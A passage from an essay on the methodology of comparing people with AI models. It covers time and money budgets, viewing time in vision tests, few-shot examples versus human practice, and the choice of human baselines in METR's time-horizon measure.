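| Wall-clock time | Which side can meet a deadline | Depends on the hardware and the number of copies |
| Forward passes | Whether a network's single pass resembles human vision at a glance | A pass through a larger network does more work, and nobody can convert passes into milliseconds |
| Reasoning tokens | Whether a model does better when it can reason for longer | People have no equivalent, and tokens from different models do different amounts of work |
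| Attempts | Which side succeeds first time, or learns from fewer tries | An attempt can last a second or a week |
| Money | Which side is worth paying for a job | Wages and prices change for reasons unrelated to ability |

None of these budgets is enough to show that a system lacks an ability, because a system that fails within one limit might succeed with a larger one. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which asks agents to write training tasks for other models, one agent scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The extra time also changed which of three groups of tasks it did best on. In a review of ability measures, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that a single score is good enough if it hardly changes with spending. So before researchers claim that a model or a person can't do something, they should raise the budget until the score levels off. If it never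 does, the claim holds only up to the largest budget they tried.

### How long people look at a picture

Even a fraction of a second can change the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 questions about pictures, 96 from each of ten existing tests, and reduced each one to a choice between the right answer and one wrong answer. It tested 100 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with all the original options. Each picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move, or until the person chose to go on, typically after about two seconds. People read the question either only after seeing the picture or both before and after.

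These are the accuracies in the online study, where guessing gives 50%:

| | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

People scored 17 points above chance in the hardest condition and 31 points above chance in the easiest. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people had time to search the picture, but only 1.8 points when they didn't. If researchers varied only one of these factors, their estimate of its effect would therefore depend on how they set the other.

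Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen did better than people who had a brief look and read the question afterwards, but only six did better than people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the other seven count as better than people therefore depends only on the viewing condition. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in both conditions.

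Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard human baseline because it is closest to how researchers usually test such models, which receive the question and the whole picture together. That seems right, but 81.0% is not the best people can do. On V\*, a test about small details in large pictures, people scored only 60.6% in this condition, while the human score published with the test is 98.95%. The published score covers all of V\* in its original format, but that can't easily explain the gap, since the two-answer format used by Kang and colleagues should be easier. More likely, people couldn't make out the details on a fixed-size screen without zooming in, a problem that unlimited time does little to solve.

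Readers usually can't tell which conditions produced a published human score. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and of the 49 that did, only one stated a time limit. The original studies may have been careful, but nobody can use their reports to repeat the human test or judge whether its conditions were fair to the model.

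A brief glimpse is also hard to simulate in a model. Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what a person would answer after seeing a picture for 80 milliseconds, or in one of the other conditions. The models' accuracy differed by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for people. Making the picture coarser had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 88% to 76% when the researchers cut the number of tokens representing a picture from 1,280 to 16. But its errors then most resembled those of people who had seen the picture for as long as they wanted without knowing the question, so a coarse picture isn't equivalent to a glimpse either.

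Turning off a language model's written reasoning is another imperfect substitute for a time limit. It removes time to think, but the model still receives the whole picture and may do some of its reasoning in the visible answer instead, as GPT-6 Astra perhaps did in ARC-AGI-3.

### Hurried people and machines

Some machine failures look much more human once people have to hurry. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran the experiment with altered cats that Firestone cites. They showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise to interrupt further processing. People then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. Most of them did worse on pictures that the researchers had altered to fool networks:

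| Pictures | Did worse than on unaltered pictures | Did worse than with the alteration upside down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 people | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The last column is a check on whether the alterations merely made the pictures harder to see. Turning an alteration upside down before adding it keeps nearly all its visual properties but breaks its match with the picture. Most people did worse with the upright version, so the match seems to matter. In another check, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane altered to favour one of them. They chose the favoured answer more often than chance, but this effect was significant only for fairly quick answers.

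Elsayed and colleagues report that the altered pictures generally don't fool people who can look for as long as they like. The evidence for this is weaker, because they rely mostly on the pictures looking right to an unhurried viewer and on an email survey of 13 participants about a spider. They also point out that unhurried people may be just as easy to fool with alterations nobody has found yet.

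Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured accuracy with and without a time limit. They showed 24 people computer-generated pictures of objects, either upright or turned to an odd angle, and asked them to choose between two names for each object. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds, followed in both cases by visual noise. Everyone then saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds to answer each one.

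| | Upright | Unusual pose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unusual poses, people who had 40 milliseconds did about as well as the networks, while people with no time limit made almost no mistakes. People with no limit could also read the two names from the start and had seen the pictures before. *HumanVQA* suggests that seeing the question early may account for some of the improvement. But accuracy rose by 18.6 points between 40 and 150 milliseconds, when only the viewing time changed, so more time clearly helped.

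Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the 96 unusual poses because another network had failed on them, which put the five networks they tested at a disadvantage. On the remaining 51, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below the nearly perfect score of people with no time limit.

The similar scores at 40 milliseconds don't mean that hurried people see as the networks do, because the networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another and much less on the same pictures as people. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its legs, while most hurried people got it right. The hurried people had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has roughly the outline of a lampshade. A short viewing time suits a study of whether the first moments of human vision resemble a single forward pass, if the researchers also compare errors. A test of whether people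 can handle unfamiliar views needs a longer viewing time, because people need the extra time to do so. For the same reason, the children and adults in the study by Huber and colleagues, who saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, might have done even better with longer.

The networks' weakness with unusual poses also didn't extend to all machines, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was about as accurate as unhurried people. But newer models still have trouble with some other visual tasks. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. Two people averaged 66.7% on 60 items, while three recent models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 18% and 30% on the same items. Two people are a very small sample, though, and the best model beat the human average by 17 points on one of the test's 12 item types.

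### When more time reverses the ranking

On tasks that take hours or days, the side that leads early may fall behind later. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from 2024, AI agents did better than human experts at small budgets but worse at large ones. METR (2026) reports the same pattern for PaperBench, a test from 2025, and suggests that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. They would then find these quickly and on a small budget, and further runs would mostly repeat them, while people would start more slowly but keep finding new kinds.

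METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people catch up with it. To estimate it, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Agents started from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead of people up to a budget of about $3,300. By the end, it had gained about 1.5% in speed, while $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

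This crossing point depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus would lose its lead after $120 if a 1% gain cost only $1,000 in human work, but would keep it until $14,400 if the gain cost $10,000. METR also re-ran the agents' solutions, because an agent that tries hundreds of noisy variations will find some that look good by luck. In the re-runs, the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared.

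*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compares agents with people in programming contests that last 10 to 14 days and have no known best answer. In the one contest matched for wall-clock time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 improved quickly but levelled off within about a day. The ten best people kept improving and overtook both agents within days. The agents ran for up to 72 hours, so any comparison beyond that point assumes they would have kept improving at their final rate. The human group may also be biased towards late improvement. If the researchers chose the top ten by final rank, they left out people who started well and then got stuck.

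To judge whether an agent learns during a long session, Liu, Mang and colleagues compare it with simply starting again many times. If all attempts are independent and come from the same source, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability

n / (n + m),

because each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. Ten times as many attempts therefore win 10 times out of 11, whatever the task. At first, agents often gained more than this from extra computation, but later they gained less, so a fresh start would eventually have been more useful than continuing. The human contestants gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before, which Liu, Mang and colleagues take as evidence that people go on learning about the problem.

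The same token budget can therefore produce different scores, depending on how it is divided into sessions. With 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle, one agent did better in three medium-length sessions than in one long session or ten short ones. By the rating that Liu, Mang and colleagues use, the three-session setup would beat the one-session setup about 82% of the time and the ten-session setup about 89% of the time.

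Some newer results show no late human lead. On four research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts at lower cost at every budget tested, so there was no crossing point. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a crossing in the other direction, in which its system matched the result of a programming contest's winner after spending $22.34 on the model, then went well past it. The system's and the winner's scores both come from the contest's public test cases, which the system could use to measure its progress, so its lead might be smaller on new test cases.

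Such crossings may also be fairly rare. Cunningham (April 2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Where that is true, the exact budget matters little. It matters most on open-ended tasks, where there is always a slightly better answer to find.

### One task under four budgets

Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an automatic test gives each solution a score. An expert who charges $100 an hour scores 30 after one hour and 75 after eight. A model takes half an hour and $20 for each attempt. Single attempts average 50, the best of 5 averages about 60, the best of 40 about 70 and the best of 1,000 about 80. (These are roughly the averages one would get if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.)

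| Budget for each side | Expert | Model | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 30 (one hour) | 60 (5 attempts) | Model |
| $800 | 75 (eight hours) | 70 (40 attempts) | Expert |
| Eight hours by the clock | 75 | 80 (about 1,000 attempts by 63 copies) | Model |
| One attempt, no time limit | 75 (eight hours) | 50 | Expert |

The expert works for eight hours and gets the same score in three of the four rows, but wins only two of them. An employer with $800 should hire the expert, while one who needs the best program by tonight and can spend $20,000 should use the model. These results show that the model can reach 75, at a cost somewhere between $800 and $20,000.

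Comparisons by money and by time both depend on an automatic test to pick out the model's best attempt. Without one, somebody has to choose among 40 or 1,000 programs, and the cost of choosing belongs in the model's budget. The expert should be able to use the same test while working. If the claim concerns people in general, the researchers should ask what several experts could do with the same money, since the best of a group will also beat its average member.

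Spending can also distort comparisons over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's task-length measure, which rates tasks by how long they take people, not models. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if agents' costs grow faster than the length of the tasks they can do, part of the apparent progress comes from extra spending.

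### Announcing the limit

People plan differently for an hour than for a week, and some agents do too. According to *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reads its deadline early and paces its work to fit. It used 60% to 75% of the time allowed, under limits that differed by a factor of 128. Halving the limit lowered its score by 11 points on five tasks, and two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any of them. On the packing puzzle, however, three sessions beat one, so evaluators have to find the best way to divide a budget for each kind of task.

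An agent that expects sixteen hours may spend the first eight on groundwork, so researchers can't stop a long run halfway and treat its score as the score for half the time. They need separate runs for each limit, and METR recommends telling both people and agents in advance what their budget is and how their work will be scored. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test for data-science agents, uses limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes because producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different capabilities.

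A generous limit also has no effect on an agent that stops early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could check their remaining time, money and computing power, but they left most of it unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. For this reason, METR's software for the speedrun prompted agents to continue. People stop early too. The ARC-AGI-3 players gave up on games after less than six of their twenty minutes. If researchers urge the agent to keep going, they should do the same for the people, and report how much of the budget each side used.

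## Matching instructions, practice and tools

People and a model can have the same time for a test but very different preparation. Psychologists normally explain a task, show an example and let people practise. Researchers often test language models zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, whereas a few-shot prompt includes a few. In one dispute about grammar, two example sentences reversed the ranking of people and models.

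### Forty practice trials against none

In the sentence "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous," the verb "interrupts" must be singular because its subject is "the boy," even though the nouns before and after "boy" are plural. Linguists call such a sentence nested because the clause about the boy sits inside the clause about the actors.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested people on sentences of this kind in Italian. People made many errors but did better than chance. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) then tested models such as GPT-2 in English, by checking which verb form a model gave the higher probability. Without a phrase like "behind the daughters", the models almost always got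 the inner verb right. With the phrase, they got it wrong more often than right if "boy" was singular and the other nouns were plural. The 2022 paper concluded that the models' grammar was brittle compared with people's.

Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the human participants had first done 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence. They also got feedback after each trial, even during the test. The models got no instructions, examples or feedback. Each setup was normal in its own field, but the difference between them made the comparison unfair.

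To narrow the difference, Lampinen put two or eight correct sentences before each test item. One two-shot prompt consisted of "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". The eight-shot prompts mixed short nested sentences like these with simple ones, such as "The dogs eat meat", and one or two longer nested ones. No example was of the hardest type or used the nouns or verbs of the test sentences.

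These are the error rates on the inner verb for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters:

| Nouns in order (the verb must match the second) | No prompt | Two examples | Eight examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural, singular, plural | 92% | 19% | 16% |
| Singular, singular, plural | 72% | 8% | 8% |
| Singular, singular, singular | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| Singular, plural, singular | 15% | 12% | 4% |
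| Plural, plural, plural | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given two examples, Chinchilla and a model a tenth of its size both did better than the trained people on every type of sentence. When Lampinen nested the hardest sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla's error rate with eight examples rose to 39%, still lower than people's on the shallower version.

### What the examples changed

The examples might have taught Chinchilla some grammar, or they might only have established what kind of text should follow. The errors without a prompt favour the second explanation. A model guessing at random would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 92% means that Chinchilla was biased towards the wrong verb. Averaged over all eight combinations of nouns, it was wrong 57% of the time when the right verb was singular and 6% of the time when it was plural. It chose a plural verb for a quarter of the sentences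 that had no plural noun. Lampinen suggests that a fixed bias like this one has more effect on hard sentences, where the model is less certain.

Lampinen also tried eight examples without nesting, such as "The dogs eat meat by the bushes". These can hardly have taught Chinchilla to handle nested clauses, but its error rate on the hardest type was still far below people's. The choice of examples did matter, however. When Lampinen shuffled sentences from different prompts together, which left singular and plural unbalanced, one of the new prompts led to notably more errors.

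Lampinen explains why foundation models need examples by contrasting them with cognitive models, which are built to explain one human ability. A cognitive model might learn only from correct sentences in a simple grammar. Researchers can test it without context because it has only done one task. A foundation model has learned from forum posts, jokes and mangled translations as well as careful prose, and a nested sentence could be the start of any of these. Testing it zero-shot, which Lampinen compares to shouting a question at a stranger in the street, gives it no examples to indicate the task.

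If this argument is right, adding a little context that doesn't contain the answer should remove the failure, and in this case it mostly did. The argument probably applies less to current chat models, whose developers train them to treat a question as a request for an answer.

Lampinen then analyzed the human data more like a model's. The first time people met the hardest type after their training, they weren't clearly better than chance. Their errors seemed to fall over later encounters, but this trend could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The evidence is limited because only 55 people met the type, five times each. With 55 first answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 percentage points, so people could have been somewhat better than chance without this data revealing it. Nobody tested people with no training, which would be the closest human equivalent of a zero-shot test.

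### What is still unmatched

The people read Italian and the models read English. English adds an ending to the singular verb ("interrupts"), while in Italian linguists regard the plural as the marked form. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues suspect this difference is why English models tended to err on singular verbs and an earlier Italian model on plural ones. The hardest type of sentence may therefore differ between the two languages.

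The response tasks also differed. People had to spot a grammatical error and could respond at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the model had to choose a verb based on the words before it. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Lampinen searched that text and found none of the test sentences and only rare examples of similar structures, but accepts that a model trained on as much text as a person reads might not do as well. This limits the study's conclusions about learning more than its conclusions about ability.

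A later study found that examples can reverse a ranking within a single language. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, used English sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy" and asked who hit whom. (The driver hit the student.) Nine people answered four questions at each of three depths:

| Depth of nesting | People | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples |
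| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clause inside another | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 61% | 50% | 100% |
| Three | 53% | 39% | 90% |

Hardt thinks the examples helped GPT-4 interpret the task. This is less certain than in Lampinen's study, because each example had the same depth as the test item and could have taught the model a pattern to copy. Adding examples also doesn't always help. At a depth of two, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fell from 64% to 47% when given five examples, so testing it only with examples would have underestimated it.

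### Demands that are not the ability

Instructions and examples matter because a test always requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra requirements auxiliary demands, a term from developmental psychology. A child may know the answer but misunderstand the question, or forget part of it. Auxiliary demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into stories adds an auxiliary demand because the child must also read and interpret them.

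Hu and Frank gave 13 open models more and less demanding versions of tests. For example, the models completed patterns of digits either by writing the answer or by assigning probabilities to a set of given answers. The models generally scored better on the less demanding versions, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller or less trained models. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. It could also exaggerate a human lead over a model if the format is effortless for people but not for the model.

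Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object that this approach leads to double standards. In the grammar tests, people judge single sentences, while researchers score a model by whether it gives a higher probability to the better sentence of a pair. Researchers cannot read such probabilities from a person's brain. Leivada and colleagues also looked for a probability cut-off that would separate good sentences from bad ones without pairing them. The best cut-off sorted only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

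The objection is fair against claims of human-like grammar, and it also applies to Lampinen's scoring. The low figures are weaker evidence that the models lack grammar, though, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A short ungrammatical sentence can easily be more probable than a long correct one. Leivada and colleagues reply that people don't need a pair to judge a sentence, so a model's need for one is itself a difference. Researchers can separate these issues by testing both people and models on single sentences and on pairs. If the model trails people only on single sentences, the format accounts for much of the gap.

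### Shuffled alphabets

It is harder to agree on what to do when one side regards a requirement as auxiliary and the other regards it as part of the ability. The dispute about analogies with a shuffled alphabet is mainly about this. Suppose the alphabet begins XYLKWBFZTNJ and ends PDICSE. If BFZT becomes BFZN, then PDIC becomes PDIS, because the last letter moves one place along. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such altered versions counterfactual tasks. They argue that a system with a general method should do about as well on the altered version as on the usual one, while a system whose method is tied to the usual version should do worse.

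Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 263 people and three GPT models analogies based on alphabets in which 2 to 20 letters had changed places or symbols had replaced the letters. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45%. On more complex problems the contrast was weaker, because people did badly too.

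*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) attributes the models' failure to difficulty with counting. GPT-4 scored 21.7% on problems with a fully shuffled alphabet. When it could write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and did about as well as people. A version that had the code tool but was told not to use it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from using the code. Asked only to count how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right just 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

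Lewis and Mitchell reply that solving these problems does not require knowing that B is the sixth letter, only understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet. They checked that the models understood this. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

Both checks are useful, and their results are compatible. Finding the letter after T only requires reading the list. Working out how T and N are related, without being told that the relation is "next", is closer to what GPT-4 failed at in the distance test. Working out such relations is arguably a large part of drawing an analogy. If so, GPT-4's trouble with distances wasn't entirely auxiliary, and the code performed part of the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

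GPT-4's code also turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one by converting BFZT and BFZN into the positions 5, 6, 7, 8 and 5, 6, 7, 9, counting from zero. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 with code can solve such analogies, but it doesn't establish how well GPT-4 reasons without code, which the people didn't have.

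Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. They used grids of digits with one digit missing and moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner. People scored 72% on the usual version and 77% on the altered one, while GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%, although it could locate the gap. The altered version may still impose a different auxiliary demand, since a model that writes from left to right may fill a gap more easily at the end. Testing this would require another experiment, such as showing the model the whole grid and then having it choose from several answers.

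People and models weren't prepared equally in these studies, but the researchers made some sensible choices. Lewis and Mitchell showed their participants a worked example. They tried a similar prompt with an example on the models, but reported results from a shorter prompt because all three models did better with it. That choice favoured the models, so it can't explain why they did worse than people. However, the models had to answer at once, while people could think first. In the test by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 without code also had to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing without code helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that when the version with code declined to answer, the researchers asked again until it answered.

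### What current models do

The best models no longer have this problem. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used, apparently without a code tool:

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
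| Kimi K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People had averaged 51.5% on the problems with steps of two letters, so four of the five models beat them. This doesn't show what GPT-4 lacked, because the newer models may be better at counting, at analogies or at both. They may also have seen the problems, which came out in 2023 and all use the same alphabet. Webb and colleagues had checked for this by testing GPT-4 with code on a new alphabet, where it did equally well, but Long and colleagues used only the original one.

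People's scores also depend on how researchers grade the answers. For example, when XKLYW becomes XYLKW, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but "swap the second and fourth letters" fits just as well. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of the wrong answers they sampled from people followed some valid alternative rule. If the same share applied to the people who averaged 51.5%, accepting such answers would raise their score to about 70%, above Qwen's 63%. Qwen's score might rise too, so researchers would have to rescore both before ranking them.

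### A procedure for matching

Before running a comparison, researchers should list what each side was told, shown, allowed to practise and allowed to use. For the nested sentences, the list would have revealed the problem immediately:

| | People | Models in 2022 | Chinchilla with eight examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told | To find grammatical errors | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shown | Every type of sentence | Nothing | Eight correct sentences, none of the hardest type |
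| Practised | 40 trials with feedback, then feedback during the test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Could use | Everything up to the end of the sentence | Only the words before the verb | Only the words before the verb |

Researchers can next give the model the same instructions and examples as people, and reproduce practice with feedback by putting earlier items, the model's answers and the right answers into its prompt. Lampinen advises researchers who refined the human examples in a pilot study to put similar care into the prompt. They should refine it on items that aren't in the test, because picking the prompt that scores best on the test inflates the score. If the model can reason in writing, people should have pen and paper.

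However, people and models may understand the same instructions differently. A model may do worse with the human instructions, as Lewis and Mitchell's did, so it is worth testing both people and models with the shared instructions and with the instructions that suit each best. As with the software for ARC-AGI-3, researchers should also check whether a tool does part of what they are trying to measure.

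Researchers should vary the conditions they can't equalize, such as the number of examples, the answer format and the order of the answers. Order had a large effect on GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's test with stories. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct answer came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second, while people were right 78% of the time with either order. Varying such conditions together is better than varying them one at a time, because they can interact, as viewing time and seeing the question early did in *HumanVQA*.

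Testing every combination of instructions, practice and tools is easy with models but not with people, who can't forget what they have practised. Two sets of instructions, three numbers of examples, two answer formats and a tool that is on or off make 24 combinations. One model can be tested on all of them, but testing 50 new people on each would require 1,200 participants. A reasonable compromise is to test people in three conditions: without preparation, with preparation that matches the model's as closely as possible, and with the preparation that suits people best.

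The report should then give the range of scores for each side. In Hardt's study, GPT-4 scored between 50% and 100% at a nesting depth of two, depending on the examples, and people scored 61% in the only condition they were tested in. The ranking depends on the examples, so researchers who claim that either side is better at nested sentences should state which examples they used. If one side's lowest score is above the other's highest, they can claim a lead for all the conditions they tried.

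## Choosing the people to compare with

Even when people and a model get the same instructions, practice and tools, the result depends on which people take the test, because a person's prior exposure includes their job, their schooling and the place where they grew up. Testing a different group can change the human baseline by a factor of ten or more.

### Rating tasks by how long people take

METR's task-length measure is built on human performance. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and then ran AI agents on them. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the agent's probability of success is

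p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes.

Most of the human completion times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they hadn't worked on the projects behind the tasks. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't already know the project could do in two hours.

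### Contractors and maintainers

To find out how much knowing the project matters, Kwa and colleagues took some real problems from one of METR's own code collections. They compared the times of the maintainers, who look after that code, with those of outside contractors. Four problems have a time for both:

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
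| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |
| Do one part of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. The contractor's work on the statistical procedure also needed changes before anyone could use it, so the smallest ratio is probably too low.

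Suppose maintainers were k times as fast as contractors on every task, and METR used their times instead. Each t would become t/k, and the same curve would fit if h became h/k, because

log(h/k) − log(t/k) = log h − log t.

o3's horizon of 110 minutes would fall to 22 minutes with k = 5 and to 6 minutes with k = 18. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the difference between using contractors and using maintainers equals 16 to 29 months of AI progress.

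Dividing every published horizon by these numbers would be a mistake, though. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them. The numbers also come from only four problems.

A constant k would leave the doubling time unchanged, but k seems to shrink as tasks get longer. Some evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four problems from the shortest class, for which METR used an estimate of 3.9 minutes each. They averaged 132 minutes on two problems from a longer class, for which METR used 120 minutes. The ratio of contractor time to estimated time was about 8 for the short problems and 1.1 for the long ones.

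This affects how fast progress appears. If a model's horizon rises from 33 to 132 minutes in contractor time, it has doubled twice, but in the annotators' time it has risen from 3.9 to 120 minutes, which is almost five doublings. Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, about 70 days compared with 143 on their own tasks for models from 2024, and they think the annotators' estimates may be partly responsible. Only six timed problems support this explanation, so it's plausible but not settled.

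The right comparison group depends on the claim. A manager deciding who should fix a bug needs to know how long the maintainers take, because the model would replace them. For a claim about ability, the contractors are a fairer match because, like the model, they start without knowing the project. The agents' results on METR's problems also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, agents failed all 30 attempts at a comment-writing job that took a maintainer five minutes.

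But contractors and agents struggled with different things. Contractors often had to look up the tools and techniques that the project used. The agents knew these but had trouble keeping track of a large body of code. Matching people and models on having no experience of the project therefore still leaves large differences in what else they have learned.

### Which attempts count

METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only. On the tasks longer than about a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues say they left out the failures because collecting enough attempts to model failure properly would have been impractical, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

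The objection is that people who would have needed a long time are more likely to give up, so the remaining times are too short. Pay may have shortened them further. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing a task faster than anyone else. METR also averages times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), estimates that the ordinary mean would be about 25% longer.

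These choices affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time. Human times are also scarce for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged task set.

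Another approach keeps the human failures and uses them as the standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, instead of requiring a fixed 50% success rate. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. This holds people and models to the same standard of reliability, but it also treats every human failure as a limit on what people can do. Applying METR's method to the human participants gives them a horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because of the incentives. If they are right, much of the faster growth may come from comparing models with people who had good reason to give up.

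### Preparing the experts

Researchers can also change how much exposure people have to a field before the test. *TasteVal* measures how well a model plans experiments and interprets the results. For comparison, it recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. To strengthen this human baseline, it paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review before starting. During the reading, the experts saw only a general description of the problem, which limited how far they could solve it in advance.

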